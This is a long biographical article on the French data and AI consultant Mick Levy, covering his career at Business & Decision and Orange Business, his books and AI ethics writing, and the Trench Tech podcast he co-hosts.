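# Mick Levy: career in data and AI consulting and work on technology ethics

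## Who is Mick Levy, and what positions has Levy held?

Mick Levy (also spelled Lévy) is a French consultant who advises companies on how to use data and artificial intelligence. Levy is strategy and innovation director at Orange Business, the arm of the French telecoms group Orange that sells network, cloud, data and AI services to organisations. Levy has also written two books for companies and co-founded Trench Tech, a French-language podcast on technology ethics.

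The job title comes from an undated author profile on the Orange Business blog. Laura Sibony gives the same title in an undated French review of Levy's second book, *iA MANiA*. The most recent dated source for it is Levy's discussion *Artificial Intelligence in 7 key points* (2017), which Orange Business last updated on 8 July 2025 and which has the job title printed below it. No source found from late 2026 confirms the post or reports a change of job.

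### Business & Decision and its sale to Orange

Nearly all the events in Levy's career that can be dated took place at Business & Decision, a French data consultancy. Such firms sell advice and engineering to organisations that hold more data than they know how to use. The consultants find out what a client's systems record, combine records from separate departments, and build reports, forecasts or automated decisions for staff to use. They also help with data governance, the rules and roles that determine who may use which data, for what purpose, and how its quality is maintained.

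Patrick Bensabat founded Business & Decision. Orange Business dates the firm to 1992 and describes it as a management consultancy and systems integrator, meaning that it also made clients' separate software work together. Its shares traded on the Paris stock exchange, but the Bensabat family held the majority. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, counted 28 subsidiaries in the group before the sale, all in IT services, especially data analysis and software. By June 2018 the group employed more than 2,400 people in 11 countries, according to Orange (2018).

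The takeover lasted just over three years. Orange announced the plan on 18 May 2017. That October, it signed a contract to buy the family's 63.98% of the capital at no more than 7.93 euros a share, subject to approval by competition authorities (Orange, 2017). On 5 June 2018, it announced that it had bought 59.10% at 7.70 euros a share (Orange, 2018). The family's other 4.88% had to wait for an inheritance procedure. Orange then offered the remaining shareholders 7.93 euros a share. Some held out until 2020, when Orange's business arm reached 95.75% of the capital and used its right to buy the last 335,168 shares compulsorily. The French markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, set this purchase for 13 July 2020, as recorded in its *Résultat de l'offre publique de retrait visant les actions de la société* (2020). At 7.93 euros a share, the whole firm was worth about 62.5 million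 euros.

Orange wanted the firm's skills in data analysis and data governance, and its knowledge of what business customers do. It also took control of management immediately. All the old directors resigned in June 2018, and three of the four new ones came from Orange. The new board appointed Béatrice Felder, who had been running Orange's business applications unit, as chief executive.

Business & Decision's parent was called Orange Business Services until February 2023, when it became Orange Business as the group presented a new strategy. Orange Business later put its own name on the Business & Decision companies in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, but the French company kept the old brand. Someone at the French firm could therefore reasonably give either Orange Business or Business & Decision as their employer. Levy's profile lists Orange Business, while the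 comment form under Levy's articles still lists Business & Decision as the company that handles readers' personal data.

### The career in order

No source for Levy's education or first job has turned up. Orange Business mentions neither in its profile, and Dunod's *Sortez vos données du frigo*, the publisher's presentation of Levy's first book, has no author biography. The date on which Levy joined Business & Decision is missing too. What remains is a run of articles and interviews, most of them dated:

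- 3 March 2015: the earliest known article by Levy on the firm's blog, *Big Data Leads Companies into a New Era* (2015). Levy was very likely on the staff by then, though in what position is unknown.
- 31 August 2017: director of business innovation, in the discussion of artificial intelligence mentioned above.
- 26 August 2021: the same title, in Levy's *Data Careers* (2021), an interview with Isabelle Barth of the French business channel Xerfi Canal.
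- After February 2021: the same title, with Business & Decision as the employer, in Opendatasoft's *How reusing and sharing data creates value for organizations*. The interview is undated, but Opendatasoft's introduction mentions the first book, which came out that month.
- At some point after August 2021: strategy and innovation director at Orange Business. No announcement of the change has surfaced, so its date is unknown.

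The 2017 entry needs a correction. In the version now online, Levy is director of business innovation "at Orange Business", which cannot be the original wording. In August 2017 Orange had not yet signed the contract to buy Business & Decision, and the name Orange Business was more than five years away. Orange has updated the name in other old texts. The headline of the press release it filed in June 2018 reads "on behalf of Orange Business Services", but the copy on its business website reads "on behalf of Orange Business". Levy's discussion was very probably changed in the same way, and the employer in 2017 was Business & Decision. The job title looks original, since an editor updating it would have used the current one.

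If that is right, the purchase made little difference to Levy's position, at least formally. Levy was director of business innovation nine months before Orange completed the purchase and still had the title three years after.

The same problem affects the length of service. Orange Business credits Levy in its profile with "20 years of experience in enterprise data capital valorisation at Orange Business". Orange has only owned Business & Decision since 2018, so nobody who came with that firm can reach twenty years under Orange before 2038. The figure may include Levy's time at Business & Decision before the sale, which would put Levy's arrival in about 2005 if the profile dates from 2025. That is possible but has no other support. Or the figure may cover Levy's whole career in data, and someone at the company added the current employer's name.

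The second explanation seems likelier, because outsiders use the figure that way. Opendatasoft calls Levy a data specialist of 20 years' standing, and Sibony writes of more than twenty years in data. Neither ties the period to an employer. Taken at face value, Opendatasoft's figure means that Levy started in data in 2001 or a little later. (Both explanations could be true, if Levy has spent the whole career at one firm. No source goes that far.)

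### What the work involves

Levy's articles suggest that the job has followed clients' interests. In 2015 clients were asking about big data, the collection and analysis of volumes too large for ordinary databases. In *The 7 Temptations of Big Data (Part 1)*, Levy (2015) warned that some expectations of it were unrealistic and would end in disappointment. In 2017 Levy discussed artificial intelligence with Jean-Luc Raffaëlli, an IT architect at the French postal group La Poste. Levy mentioned that the consulting firm was carrying out studies for several customers who wanted "data-centric" IT systems. This meant rebuilding a company's systems so that many new applications could use the same data, often in real time.

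A series followed on data mesh, an approach in which each part of a business manages its own data, under common rules and on shared technology, instead of handing it to one central team. After ChatGPT was released, Levy wrote about how to choose uses for generative AI and deploy it in stages. One article covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant company documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question.

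Levy's job also involved recruitment. In the 2021 interview, Levy told Barth that the company was hiring heavily and had needed to create its own school, the École de la Data, to train technical staff and non-specialists for data jobs. Levy sorted those jobs into four circles: data analysts and data scientists, who work on the uses of data; engineers and architects, who make the systems run reliably and at scale; a third group that handles governance; and a fourth, including the data protection officer, that handles trust and ethics. Levy advised clients to start by asking the people who already knew the business what more they could do with better data, rather than by hiring for all of these roles.

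The most detailed account of the consulting itself is the interview with Opendatasoft, a company that sells software for sharing data. In it Levy set out the six "pillars" that Business & Decision used to help a client define a data strategy. They are rather abstract as Levy lists them, so it helps to run one case through all six. Suppose a chain of shops wants to set each shop's sales target according to the real potential of its catchment area. (Levy gave Barth a similar example of a forecast, without naming a client. The details below are illustrative.)

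1. Use cases. The client looks for uses of data that would create value. The chain asks its sales managers what they would like to know about their customers, discusses the answers in a workshop, and picks the shop targets as a first project.
2. Culture. Levy considers the lack of a data culture the main difficulty, because departments that have never shared data tend to distrust the request. The chain runs training for all staff and puts a representative of the data team in each department. Senior managers have to treat data as a company asset and pay for it accordingly.
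3. Governance. The client settles on a single definition of its data, with rules for access and reuse. If the chain's finance department counts a sale at delivery and its shops count it at the till, a forecast that mixes the two will be wrong. Levy recommends appointing a data governance officer and warns that the work is long and complex. The advice is to begin with an easily identified problem such as poor data quality, which customers notice directly.
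4. Responsibility. The client adopts policies on data protection, security, AI ethics, and environmental and social standards. Here the chain would have to decide whether the forecast may draw on individual loyalty-card records or only on totals for each area.
5. Technology. The client chooses its tools once it knows the uses and the governance rules. The chain needs a platform on which a shop manager can find figures without technical training, and through which its various programs can exchange data under controlled access.
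6. Execution. The client sets a budget, goals, a timetable and an organisational structure. The chain decides who is in charge of the forecast and when the other regions will get it.

Levy recommends taking one simple use case with motivated employees through all six, then repeating this on a larger scale. The six are not phases to complete one after the other. A client that tried to finish changing its culture before it started on governance might never get to the forecast.

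The starting point also varies by industry. Banks, insurers, energy companies and retailers already have plenty of data and some experience using it, so a retail chain, for example, is a fairly easy client. Manufacturers, builders and farms first had to find ways to collect data, often with sensors, and then learn to use it.

Business & Decision also sold a one-day "Data Mesh Boot Camp". Participants left with action plans for three months, one year and three years.

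It is hard to tell from the interview how well any of this works. Levy reports that some clients had identified more than a hundred use cases after a few months, but these are ideas, and a client could have a hundred of them without a working forecast. Levy also says that companies with quick results have a chief data officer who coordinates the projects, invest heavily, and involve every department. This is a practitioner's impression of the firm's own clients. Levy does not name them, give financial results, or compare them with companies that did the same things without quick results. The advice on technology calls for some extra caution because Levy recommends data marketplaces (internal catalogues where staff find and request data) and names Opendatasoft's own platform as a support for them. The advice to start small and settle the rules before buying software does not depend on that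 product.

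## How did AI ethics enter Levy's writing and speaking?

Levy came to AI ethics through data protection law. Levy explained the GDPR, the European Union's law on personal data, to companies before writing about the ethics of AI. Levy's first remarks on AI risk came in a conversation about privacy in August 2017, and the subject remained a minor part of Levy's work for years afterwards. Of the 16 posts Orange Business lists under Levy's name, one is a one-minute video on the GDPR and one is about trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose use meets stated standards of law, safety, privacy and fairness. The other 14 have titles about technology and what companies can do with it.

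In these texts, Levy gives no personal reason for taking up ethics. Levy's reasons are that a company has to obey the law, keep its users' trust and answer for what its systems do. Levy's employer, Orange Business, sells help with all three. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper for clients that quotes Levy at length, the company says it puts trust "at the core of its model". That commercial interest could explain the articles by itself, but it is little evidence of Levy's convictions either way.

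### Privacy in the 2017 discussion

Levy's 2017 discussion with Jean-Luc Raffaëlli of La Poste, *Artificial Intelligence in 7 key points*, doesn't turn to privacy until the seventh point. Raffaëlli was the first to bring up society, saying early on that it was often at the centre of debates about AI. Levy opened the seventh point by saying that companies could no longer avoid the challenge of privacy, respect for people and the confidentiality of their data.

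Levy complained that the GDPR, which was due to apply from May 2018, barely touched on AI, and named article 22 as the only article to mention it directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of a loan, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has consented. Levy overstated the point slightly, since articles 13 to 15 also oblige organisations to tell people about such decisions and the logic behind them. But the GDPR had no rules written specifically for AI, and the EU did not adopt any until 2024.

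The gap matters more given how Levy defined AI in the same conversation. Borrowing from Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, he described it as a machine's capacity to make complex decisions for which humans cannot write down the rules in advance. Without written rules, nobody can look up why the bank refused the loan. Levy did not draw that conclusion in 2017, but he later returned to the problem, calling it explainability.

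Levy also mentioned the warnings of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and said that citizens, "indeed, humanity", needed protection from two major risks: unethical use of AI and the technology overtaking people. Levy wanted this protection "without stifling creativity, competitiveness and the major progress" that AI makes possible, but admitted that this was not simple and did not say which rules would achieve it.

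Raffaëlli's worries were mostly about business, including intrusive AI products from outside suppliers, a retreat from open-source software, and the loss of trade secrets once machines do more of a company's work. Raffaëlli recommended "privacy by design", or building data protection into a system from the start. Levy's later advice on "ethics by design" applies the same idea more widely.

### One chapter in fifteen, and one job in the fourth circle

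Levy's first book, *Sortez vos données du frigo* ("Get your data out of the fridge"), came out in February 2021. According to Dunod, Levy argues that companies optimise everything else but leave their data sitting in databases, like food in a fridge, and that they should take it out and heat it up with AI. Some clients have adopted the image. In the white paper by Orange Business, Luc Barnaud, the chief data and AI officer of the French banking group BPCE, talks of taking the bank's data "out of the fridge".

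The book's four parts cover data as a raw material, big data and AI, the company organised around data, and a method for running projects. Chapter 10 of 15, "Data + iA = éthique : équation impossible ?" ("Data + AI = ethics: an impossible equation?"), is about ethics. It is in the third part, between the chapters on data governance and data jobs, so Levy treats ethics as something a company has to organise. Dunod also lists how to build algorithms worthy of trust among the book's questions. The book therefore raised the theme of the 2024 article three years earlier.

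No extract or interview found so far gives the chapter's answer. Levy presumably concludes that the equation is possible, since Dunod bills the book as a manifesto for the "intensive and responsible" use of data, and he could hardly argue for using more data otherwise. Intensive use and responsible use can conflict, though. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for an incompatible one. A shop that holds addresses to deliver parcels can't simply use them to predict which households are short of money. How Levy handles this conflict is the main thing to look for in the chapter.

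In the August 2021 interview with Xerfi Canal, Levy predicted that companies using AI algorithms would increasingly have someone in charge of ethics. This person would join the data protection officer, a post that the GDPR had made prominent in 2018, in the fourth of Levy's circles of data work. By 2024 Levy was recommending that companies appoint a chief ethics officer. The GDPR forbids an employer to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, but it gives no equivalent protection to an ethics officer who objects to a profitable project.

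### The article on trustworthy AI

*How can we deploy trustworthy AI?* (Levy, 2024) is the fullest statement of Levy's position. It is dated 6 June 2024, but Levy probably wrote most of it in the second half of 2023. Levy calls the text "this section", as if it came from a longer guide, and mentions Google's Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. The latest step Levy reports in the making of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, is the European Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023, which only settled its negotiating position. The Parliament passed the final law in March 2024, but the old account was still in place when Orange Business last updated the article in August 2025, a year after the law came into force.

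Levy says that disinformation, the homogenisation of thought and the treatment of low-paid click workers are all part of AI ethics, but limits the article to what a business must consider when it deploys generative AI. The question is then where, under what conditions and within what limits a particular group will find it acceptable to use AI or be exposed to it. This test is practical because a company can ask people, but it is weak on its own. Job applicants, for example, may accept a screening tool because they cannot see that it marks them down unfairly.

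Levy also adds requirements that don't depend on acceptance, starting with the AI Act. Levy says companies should list their uses of AI and sort them by risk into minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Levy approves of the law, believing it draws a clear line on uses with serious social effects and sets Europe apart from China's reliance on facial recognition and social scoring. Levy does not repeat the 2017 worry about stifling progress.

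Levy traces the next three problems to machine learning itself. A hypothetical company that uses a language model to draft its job advertisements can illustrate them. One of Levy's own examples comes from the same field.

- Fairness. A model learns from text that over-represents some groups and ways of thinking. Levy cites the American start-up Textio, which tested ChatGPT on 167 drafts of job postings and found biases of age, gender and ethnicity. The company would have to test its own drafts in the same way. Levy also recommends statistical tests of training data and more varied teams of developers.
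- Transparency. Users must always know when they are dealing with an AI. The company must also be able to explain how the system reached its result, and Levy suggests showing which sources it used. If the model drew on last year's advertisement, a recruiter can check the draft against it. But a list of sources does not explain why the model chose one phrase over another, so this solves only part of the problem.
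- Accountability. The company remains legally responsible for what its AI does. If a discriminatory advertisement goes out, it cannot blame the model, and automation may have repeated the fault in hundreds of others.

Levy also raises environmental concerns. Because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, he argues that companies should adapt existing models instead of building their own, so that the original training serves many uses.

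The article ends by recommending twelve actions, six for specialists and six for the company. Specialists should build ethics in from the start, check that training data is representative, test algorithms against ethical criteria, audit them in use, prefer frugal models, and sign a code such as the Data Scientist's Hippocratic Oath. The company should obey the GDPR and the AI Act, appoint the ethics officer, adopt a charter, teach staff about the risks, be open with users, and keep the ability to take back control from AI.

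These actions differ a lot in how much they demand. Obeying the law is compulsory anyway, and a company can adopt a charter in an afternoon without changing anything else. Regular audits are costly but could stop a bad system. The last action may be the hardest, and Levy does not explain how to carry it out. Switching off a chatbot is easy, but a retailer whose software has placed its orders for three years can only take back control if somebody still knows how to order stock. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks towards a goal that a person sets, make this harder still. Levy predicted in the 2025 white paper by Orange Business that agents could arrive "quite soon".

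### The 68 percent

Levy opens the article with the unsourced claim that 68% of employees use ChatGPT at work without their employer's knowledge. The most likely source is *Les Français et les IA génératives*, a survey that the polling firm Ifop carried out for the consultancy Talan in May 2023. Levy cites this survey later in the article on another point, and Orange Business, in its white paper, attributes the 68% figure to Ifop.

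Ifop questioned 1,008 adults in France. Only 7% of them used generative AI for work, and Ifop asked this group whether they had told their superior. A quarter had, 52% had not, and 23% had no superior. Among the roughly 50 to 60 people who had a superior, 68% had not told them, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Ifop considered the numbers too small to break down further.

So the figure describes only employees who already used generative AI at work, since just 21% of all the employees surveyed used it anywhere, including at home. Levy also infers that more than two in three companies are unintentionally sharing personal or confidential data. That doesn't follow either, because a share of companies can't be reliably inferred from a share of employees, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula hasn't shared any such data.

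The other possible source is Eddy (2023), *Employees Tap ChatGPT, but Keep It Quiet*, which reported a Fishbowl survey of 11,793 professionals. In that survey, 43% used AI tools for work, and 68% of those users kept it quiet. The match with Ifop's number seems to be a coincidence. If Levy took the figure from Eddy, he made the same mistake, and the correct share of respondents would be about 29%.

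The July 2025 white paper correctly words the finding that 68% of employees who use generative AI at work do so without informing their manager, but the figure was out of date by then. When Ifop repeated the question in March 2025, the share had fallen to 49% (*Les Français et les IA génératives*, 2025). Levy's practical point still holds. When about half of users don't tell their manager, there is still plenty of unsupervised use, and a company that wants to protect confidential data has good reason to offer its staff an approved tool.

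Levy's other figure from the 2023 survey, also 68%, is the share of French people with fears about generative AI, and it is correct. Levy attributes distrust of AI partly to real legal and ethical questions and partly to "irrational fears fuelled by science fiction" and sensational headlines. The survey offers mixed support for the second explanation. Of people who had heard of generative AI, 73% were afraid of it, compared with 57% of those who had not, and graduates were more afraid than people without qualifications. But among those who had heard of it, users were somewhat less afraid than non-users. Ifop did not ask what people feared, so its results don't show how much of the fear was irrational. It did ask whether states should impose binding rules on the use of generative AI, and 68% were in favour. Levy doesn't mention this result, though it would have helped the case for the AI Act.

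### *iA MANiA* and the small i

In the second book, ethics reached the cover. The subtitle of *iA MANiA* promises "uses, ethics, strategy" and lasting value for the company. The book has 285 pages and an introduction by Cédric Villani, the mathematician who led the French government's 2018 report on AI. Its publisher and date remain unknown. It probably came after the white paper of July 2025, in which Orange Business presents three kinds of AI in succession and agents as the next step. In the book, as Sibony describes it, there are four families:

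- analytical AI, which finds patterns in figures and makes forecasts
- perceptive AI, which recognises things such as images
- generative AI, which produces text, pictures or video
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks

There are again 101 uses, grouped this time by the company's goal: to innovate, to master its business environment, to give customers an advantage, or to work more efficiently. Levy's main argument is that everyday AI no longer sets a company apart, any more than e-mail does, and that checking the output often takes up the time saved. As in the first book, he argues that the real gain comes from AI that draws on the company's own data.

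The cover also states that 88% of companies say they use AI and 6% get measurable value from it. Sibony repeats the figures without a source, and their origin has not been traced. They are hard to compare without definitions of "use" and "measurable value". A company can truthfully say it uses AI if a few employees have a chatbot, and measurable value might mean anything from a documented saving to a visible rise in profit.

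Levy explains the spelling "iA" at the start of the book. In French the first letter stands for *intelligence*, and Levy denies it the capital that Sibony says belongs to great human values such as Justice and Truth. Levy wants to take the mystery out of the technology and avoid crediting it with human qualities. The spelling is older than the book, since it appears in the chapter titles of 2021, but it isn't used consistently. On the Orange Business blog, two French titles on generative AI have "iA" while the one on trustworthy AI has "IA", though an editor may have changed it. Levy was less wary in 2017, finding it exciting that an intelligence could take shape "within an object or a humanoid form", whereas Raffaëlli objected that pictures of humanoid robots got in the way of understanding.

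Sibony's review is warm, and no critical review has surfaced. It covers the book's business uses in some detail but reports no ethical argument beyond the one about spelling. Sibony says readers will not learn from the book whether AI will destroy or save humanity, and counts this as a merit. Sibony is impatient with talk of killer machines, but no quotation from the book shows whether Levy is too. Levy may consider the question unanswerable, or just out of place in a book for managers. Outside the podcast, Levy's most direct statement on the matter is still the one from 2017, which counted being overtaken among the major risks.

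## What is Trench Tech, and what does Levy do there?

Trench Tech is a talk-show podcast about how technology changes society. Levy hosts it with Cyrille Chaudoit, and until some time after November 2024 they had a third host, Thibaut Le Masne. The podcast covers much that Levy leaves out of texts written for companies. In a 2024 article on trustworthy AI, for instance, Levy named disinformation as part of AI ethics and then set it aside, but it had been the subject of an hour-long discussion with a historian on the podcast that February.

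### Founding and hosts

The podcast most likely began in 2022. Motherbase's *Trench Tech*, an entry in a directory of organisations, gives that year and places the podcast in Nantes, in western France. Rephonic's *Trench Tech*, an undated page in a podcast directory, puts the launch "3 years ago". That page probably dates from late 2025 or after, because it lists an instalment of Laura Sibony's column, which first appeared in the podcast's credits between March and September 2025. The two directories therefore roughly agree. The season numbers also fit, since the team recorded the sixth episode of the third season on 23 February 2024. The podcast's episode notes give no founding date.

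Sibony calls Levy a co-founder of Trench Tech, but no source found names any other founder. The best evidence of who they were is the credit for "conception et animation" (design and presentation) in the episode notes. Chaudoit, Le Masne and Levy share that credit for Trench Tech's *All Star IA : quels nouveaux équilibres*, a live debate from 7 November 2024. All three were probably founders, although Chaudoit or Le Masne could have joined later.

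The credits of Trench Tech's *Notre numérique n'est-il qu'une parenthèse ?*, an extract from an interview of 21 March 2025, no longer name Le Masne, and neither do later credits. So Le Masne stopped hosting at some point between the live debate and the publication of that extract. The recording date isn't a safe end point because the team can write its notes later, as it did for the episode of 23 February 2024, whose notes cite a report dated 4 March. No announcement or reason was found. Levy and Chaudoit were still hosting on 28 November 2025, the date of the newest full episode found.

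In a statement on why they make the programme, reproduced by Motherbase, the hosts say that technology is central to the great changes in the world and invite the public to rethink its relationship with technology. They argue that people who understand their technological environment better can help make it more inclusive, more ethical and therefore more sustainable.

The motto, "Esprits Critiques pour une Tech Éthique" ("critical minds for ethical technology"), summarizes this. In French, *esprit critique* means the habit of examining a claim before accepting it, so the motto doesn't commit the hosts to opposing technology. But it leaves out how criticism leads to change, since listeners who have learned to see what is wrong with a surveillance system still need a law, a vote or a purchasing decision to change it.

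### An hour of interview, with columns in between

According to its notes, Trench Tech's 2024 episode on disinformation, *Guerre de l'information*, opened with an introduction of nearly four minutes. The hosts then interviewed the historian David Colon of Sciences Po, a university in Paris, for about 50 minutes in three parts. Two columns of a little over four minutes each separated the parts, one on the AI Act and one on anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as people. The hosts ended with a debrief. By the autumn of 2025 they had simplified the format to two interview parts with one column between them.

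Eight people had a regular column by September 2025. Emmanuel Goffi covers philosophy in *La Philo Tech*, and Gérald Holubowicz covers social history in *On refait la Tech*. There are also Laurent Guérin's *Un Moment d'Égarement* ("a moment of madness"), Fabienne Billat's *Patch Tech*, Louis de Diesbach's *La Tech entre les lignes* ("tech between the lines"), Sandrine Charpentier's *Elles font la Tech* ("the women who make tech") and Virginie Martins de Nobrega's *Débats en Technocratie*. Sibony, the latest to join, has *Mémoire Vive*, the French term for a computer's working memory. One instalment uses a story by the novelist Joseph Roth to discuss authenticity and the danger of losing the taste for creating things.

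The columnists give their own views, and some go well beyond Levy's articles. In *IA : Cette confusion conceptuelle qui met l'humanité en danger*, Goffi separates ethics from *déontologie*, a word French speakers mostly use for a profession's code of conduct. He contrasts a top-down approach in Jeremy Bentham with a bottom-up one in Immanuel Kant. Bentham coined the word "deontology", though English-speaking readers may find the contrast odd because they associate the word with Kant's ethics of duty. Goffi most likely means that a code comes down to professionals from an authority, whereas Kant expects people to work out their duties by their own reasoning. On this reading, a data scientist could follow the code exactly and still wrong somebody. The same would apply to the charter and the oath that Levy recommends to companies.

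In *Une violence structurelle*, Holubowicz objects to calling the heads of technology companies arrogant, because the word excuses them. Holubowicz argues that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and their peers inflict structural violence on democracies, meaning harm that comes from the way power is organised. If so, replacing them with more modest chief executives would not fix the problem, because successors with the same power would do much the same damage.

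The team also publishes columns and short interview extracts as separate episodes. In *Doit-on adopter toutes les technologies*, a column that first aired in an interview with Irénée Régnauld, Holubowicz asks whether being unable to stop progress means people must adopt every new technology. *IA et création artistique sont-elles compatibles* is a short extract from an October 2025 interview with Marion Carré, founder of AskMona, a company that uses AI to let people converse with works of art. The 273 episodes that Rephonic counts, at two a week, therefore include far fewer than 273 full interviews.

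No dated audience figure or award has been found. At least one outside organisation, Waag, a Dutch institute that works on technology and society, recommends the podcast. Its recommendation, *Trench Tech*, describes the programme as more intellectually ambitious than most technology podcasts and suggests it to people whose clients feel that something is wrong with digital technology but can't say what.

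### Episodes with Levy as host

Trench Tech credits Levy as a host of all the episodes below. Its notes summarise the guests' arguments but don't record which host asked what, so Levy's reactions are unknown. The debriefs are probably the best place to look for them. No 2026 episode on AI risk or governance was found, but several from 2025 cover related subjects.

In March 2025 the guest was Stéphane Schultz, a specialist in digital transformation and the author of *Après la tech*, a book on digital technology and ecology. The question was whether people still know why they use digital technology. Schultz says they know how to use it but not why, whereas in the fight against climate change they know why they are acting (to cut carbon dioxide) but not always how.

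Schultz also describes the digital industry as a *passager clandestin*, which means a stowaway and, in economics, a free rider. It grew by using existing infrastructure and encouraged people to keep buying equipment. Schultz blames free services for an immense waste of resources. Someone who pays nothing to store ten thousand photographs, for example, has little reason to delete any, though the servers still use electricity. Schultz thinks this period may be ending and wonders whether the American technology giants will pass into history, as the Rockefellers and Bell Labs did.

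The contrast with climate policy is a little too simple, because plenty of digital technology has an obvious purpose, such as hospital scans. Schultz's argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, where nobody decides how much computing is enough. Levy's consulting method can establish the purpose of one client's project, but not whether all such projects together are worth the energy.

A month later, Trench Tech covered the state's use of algorithms in *France : algorithmes publics hors la loi* ("France: public algorithms outside the law"), an episode with Soizic Pénicaud, who researches the subject. The episode is about scoring systems in the French administration that most people don't suspect exist. Such a system might estimate how likely each benefit claim is to contain an error, so that officials can check the highest scores first. Claimants who don't know they have a score can't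 contest it, so in its notes Trench Tech treats poor transparency as a problem for fundamental rights. The title presumably refers to a 2016 French law that requires public bodies to tell people when they have used an algorithm to decide an individual case. In his 2024 article, Levy asks companies for similar transparency.

The episode of 4 September 2025 was much more political. The journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet had just written *Apocalypse Nerds*, a book about what they call technofascism. They argue, in Trench Tech's summary, that Donald Trump's second term, elite accelerationism and the power of technology form one coherent project, which threatens democracy, institutions and civil liberties. (Accelerationists want technological change to happen as fast as possible, with few political limits.) The guests start with the ideologues and the "purification" of the state.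 Their examples include migration policy, the transfer of core state functions to private companies, and surveillance. They then discuss the spread of these models to Europe and what governments and citizens could do to slow it.

A sceptic could accept every example and still deny that they form a coherent project, because a company that sells surveillance software to the immigration police may only want the contract. The ideologues' writings can show what they intend, but to show that they are succeeding, Hadjadji and Tesquet also need evidence that policymakers share those aims or act on them. The notes do not allow for this doubt and state that technofascism is "no longer a hypothesis". But the notes are unsigned, so we can't infer Levy's opinion from them.

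The hosts invite critics of technology as well as people with other views. The three guests at their live debate in 2024 were the philosopher Marius Bertolucci, author of a book on how AI diminishes people; the innovation director Fatie Toko, author of one on whether technology could save the world; and the economist Julien Pillot. Each had three minutes to present an idea for more ethical technology. They then spent about twenty minutes debating whether AI augments or diminishes people, and another twenty on whether it makes society more or less democratic.

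The Trench Tech episode closest to Levy's job is *IA et travail*, from 28 November 2025. In it, Apolline Guillot, editor-in-chief of the French publication Philonomist, discussed whether AI frees workers or alienates them from their own work. According to the notes, her answer is that the promise of freedom is a trap and that AI creates a new form of alienation.

Part of the argument concerns identity. Someone who was proud of writing well and now mostly corrects a model's drafts may have more free time but less idea of what they are good at. Guillot connects this with "Promethean shame", the philosopher Günther Anders's term for the shame people feel when they find themselves inferior to their machines. The argument also concerns cooperation, which companies lose when they optimise everything. If a new employee asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, the answer may come faster, but the colleague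 never finds out what the newcomer is struggling with.

Trench Tech also promises to explain why everyone uses ChatGPT at home while AI in companies is a "catastrophe". Levy's second book is also about companies that get little from AI. Levy's remedy, to build on the company's own data, could solve that problem without answering most of Guillot's objections, since a profitable system can still alienate the people who work with it. In an extract that Rephonic lists, an unnamed speaker is blunter about employers' motives and reports more often seeing AI projects that are really about "algorithmic management", in which software assigns, times or assesses people's work.

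### The podcast and the consulting job

Levy hosts a programme on which guests criticise some uses of AI, while working for a company that sells AI services. Nobody appears to have raised this as a problem in print, and Levy has not discussed it in any source found. Sibony mentions both roles in the same sentence, but only as evidence that Levy knows the subject.

The closest thing to a comment on the podcast's independence is an Apple Podcasts review, reproduced by Rephonic, in which a listener praises its independent approach at a time when people don't know who is paying whom to talk. The review refers to three hosts, so it probably describes the period before Le Masne left, and it does not mention their employers. The full credits from 2024 and 2025 name a studio at ISEG Nantes, a communication school, and several also name the technical supplier MonstudioTV. None of them lists Orange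 Business, or anyone else, as a sponsor.

Sibony, who wrote the only review found so far of Levy's second book, *iA MANiA*, is a columnist on Trench Tech. Sibony mentions in the review that Levy co-founded the podcast, but not that Sibony has a column there. The account of the book's contents may be accurate, but the praise carries less weight because it comes from a colleague.
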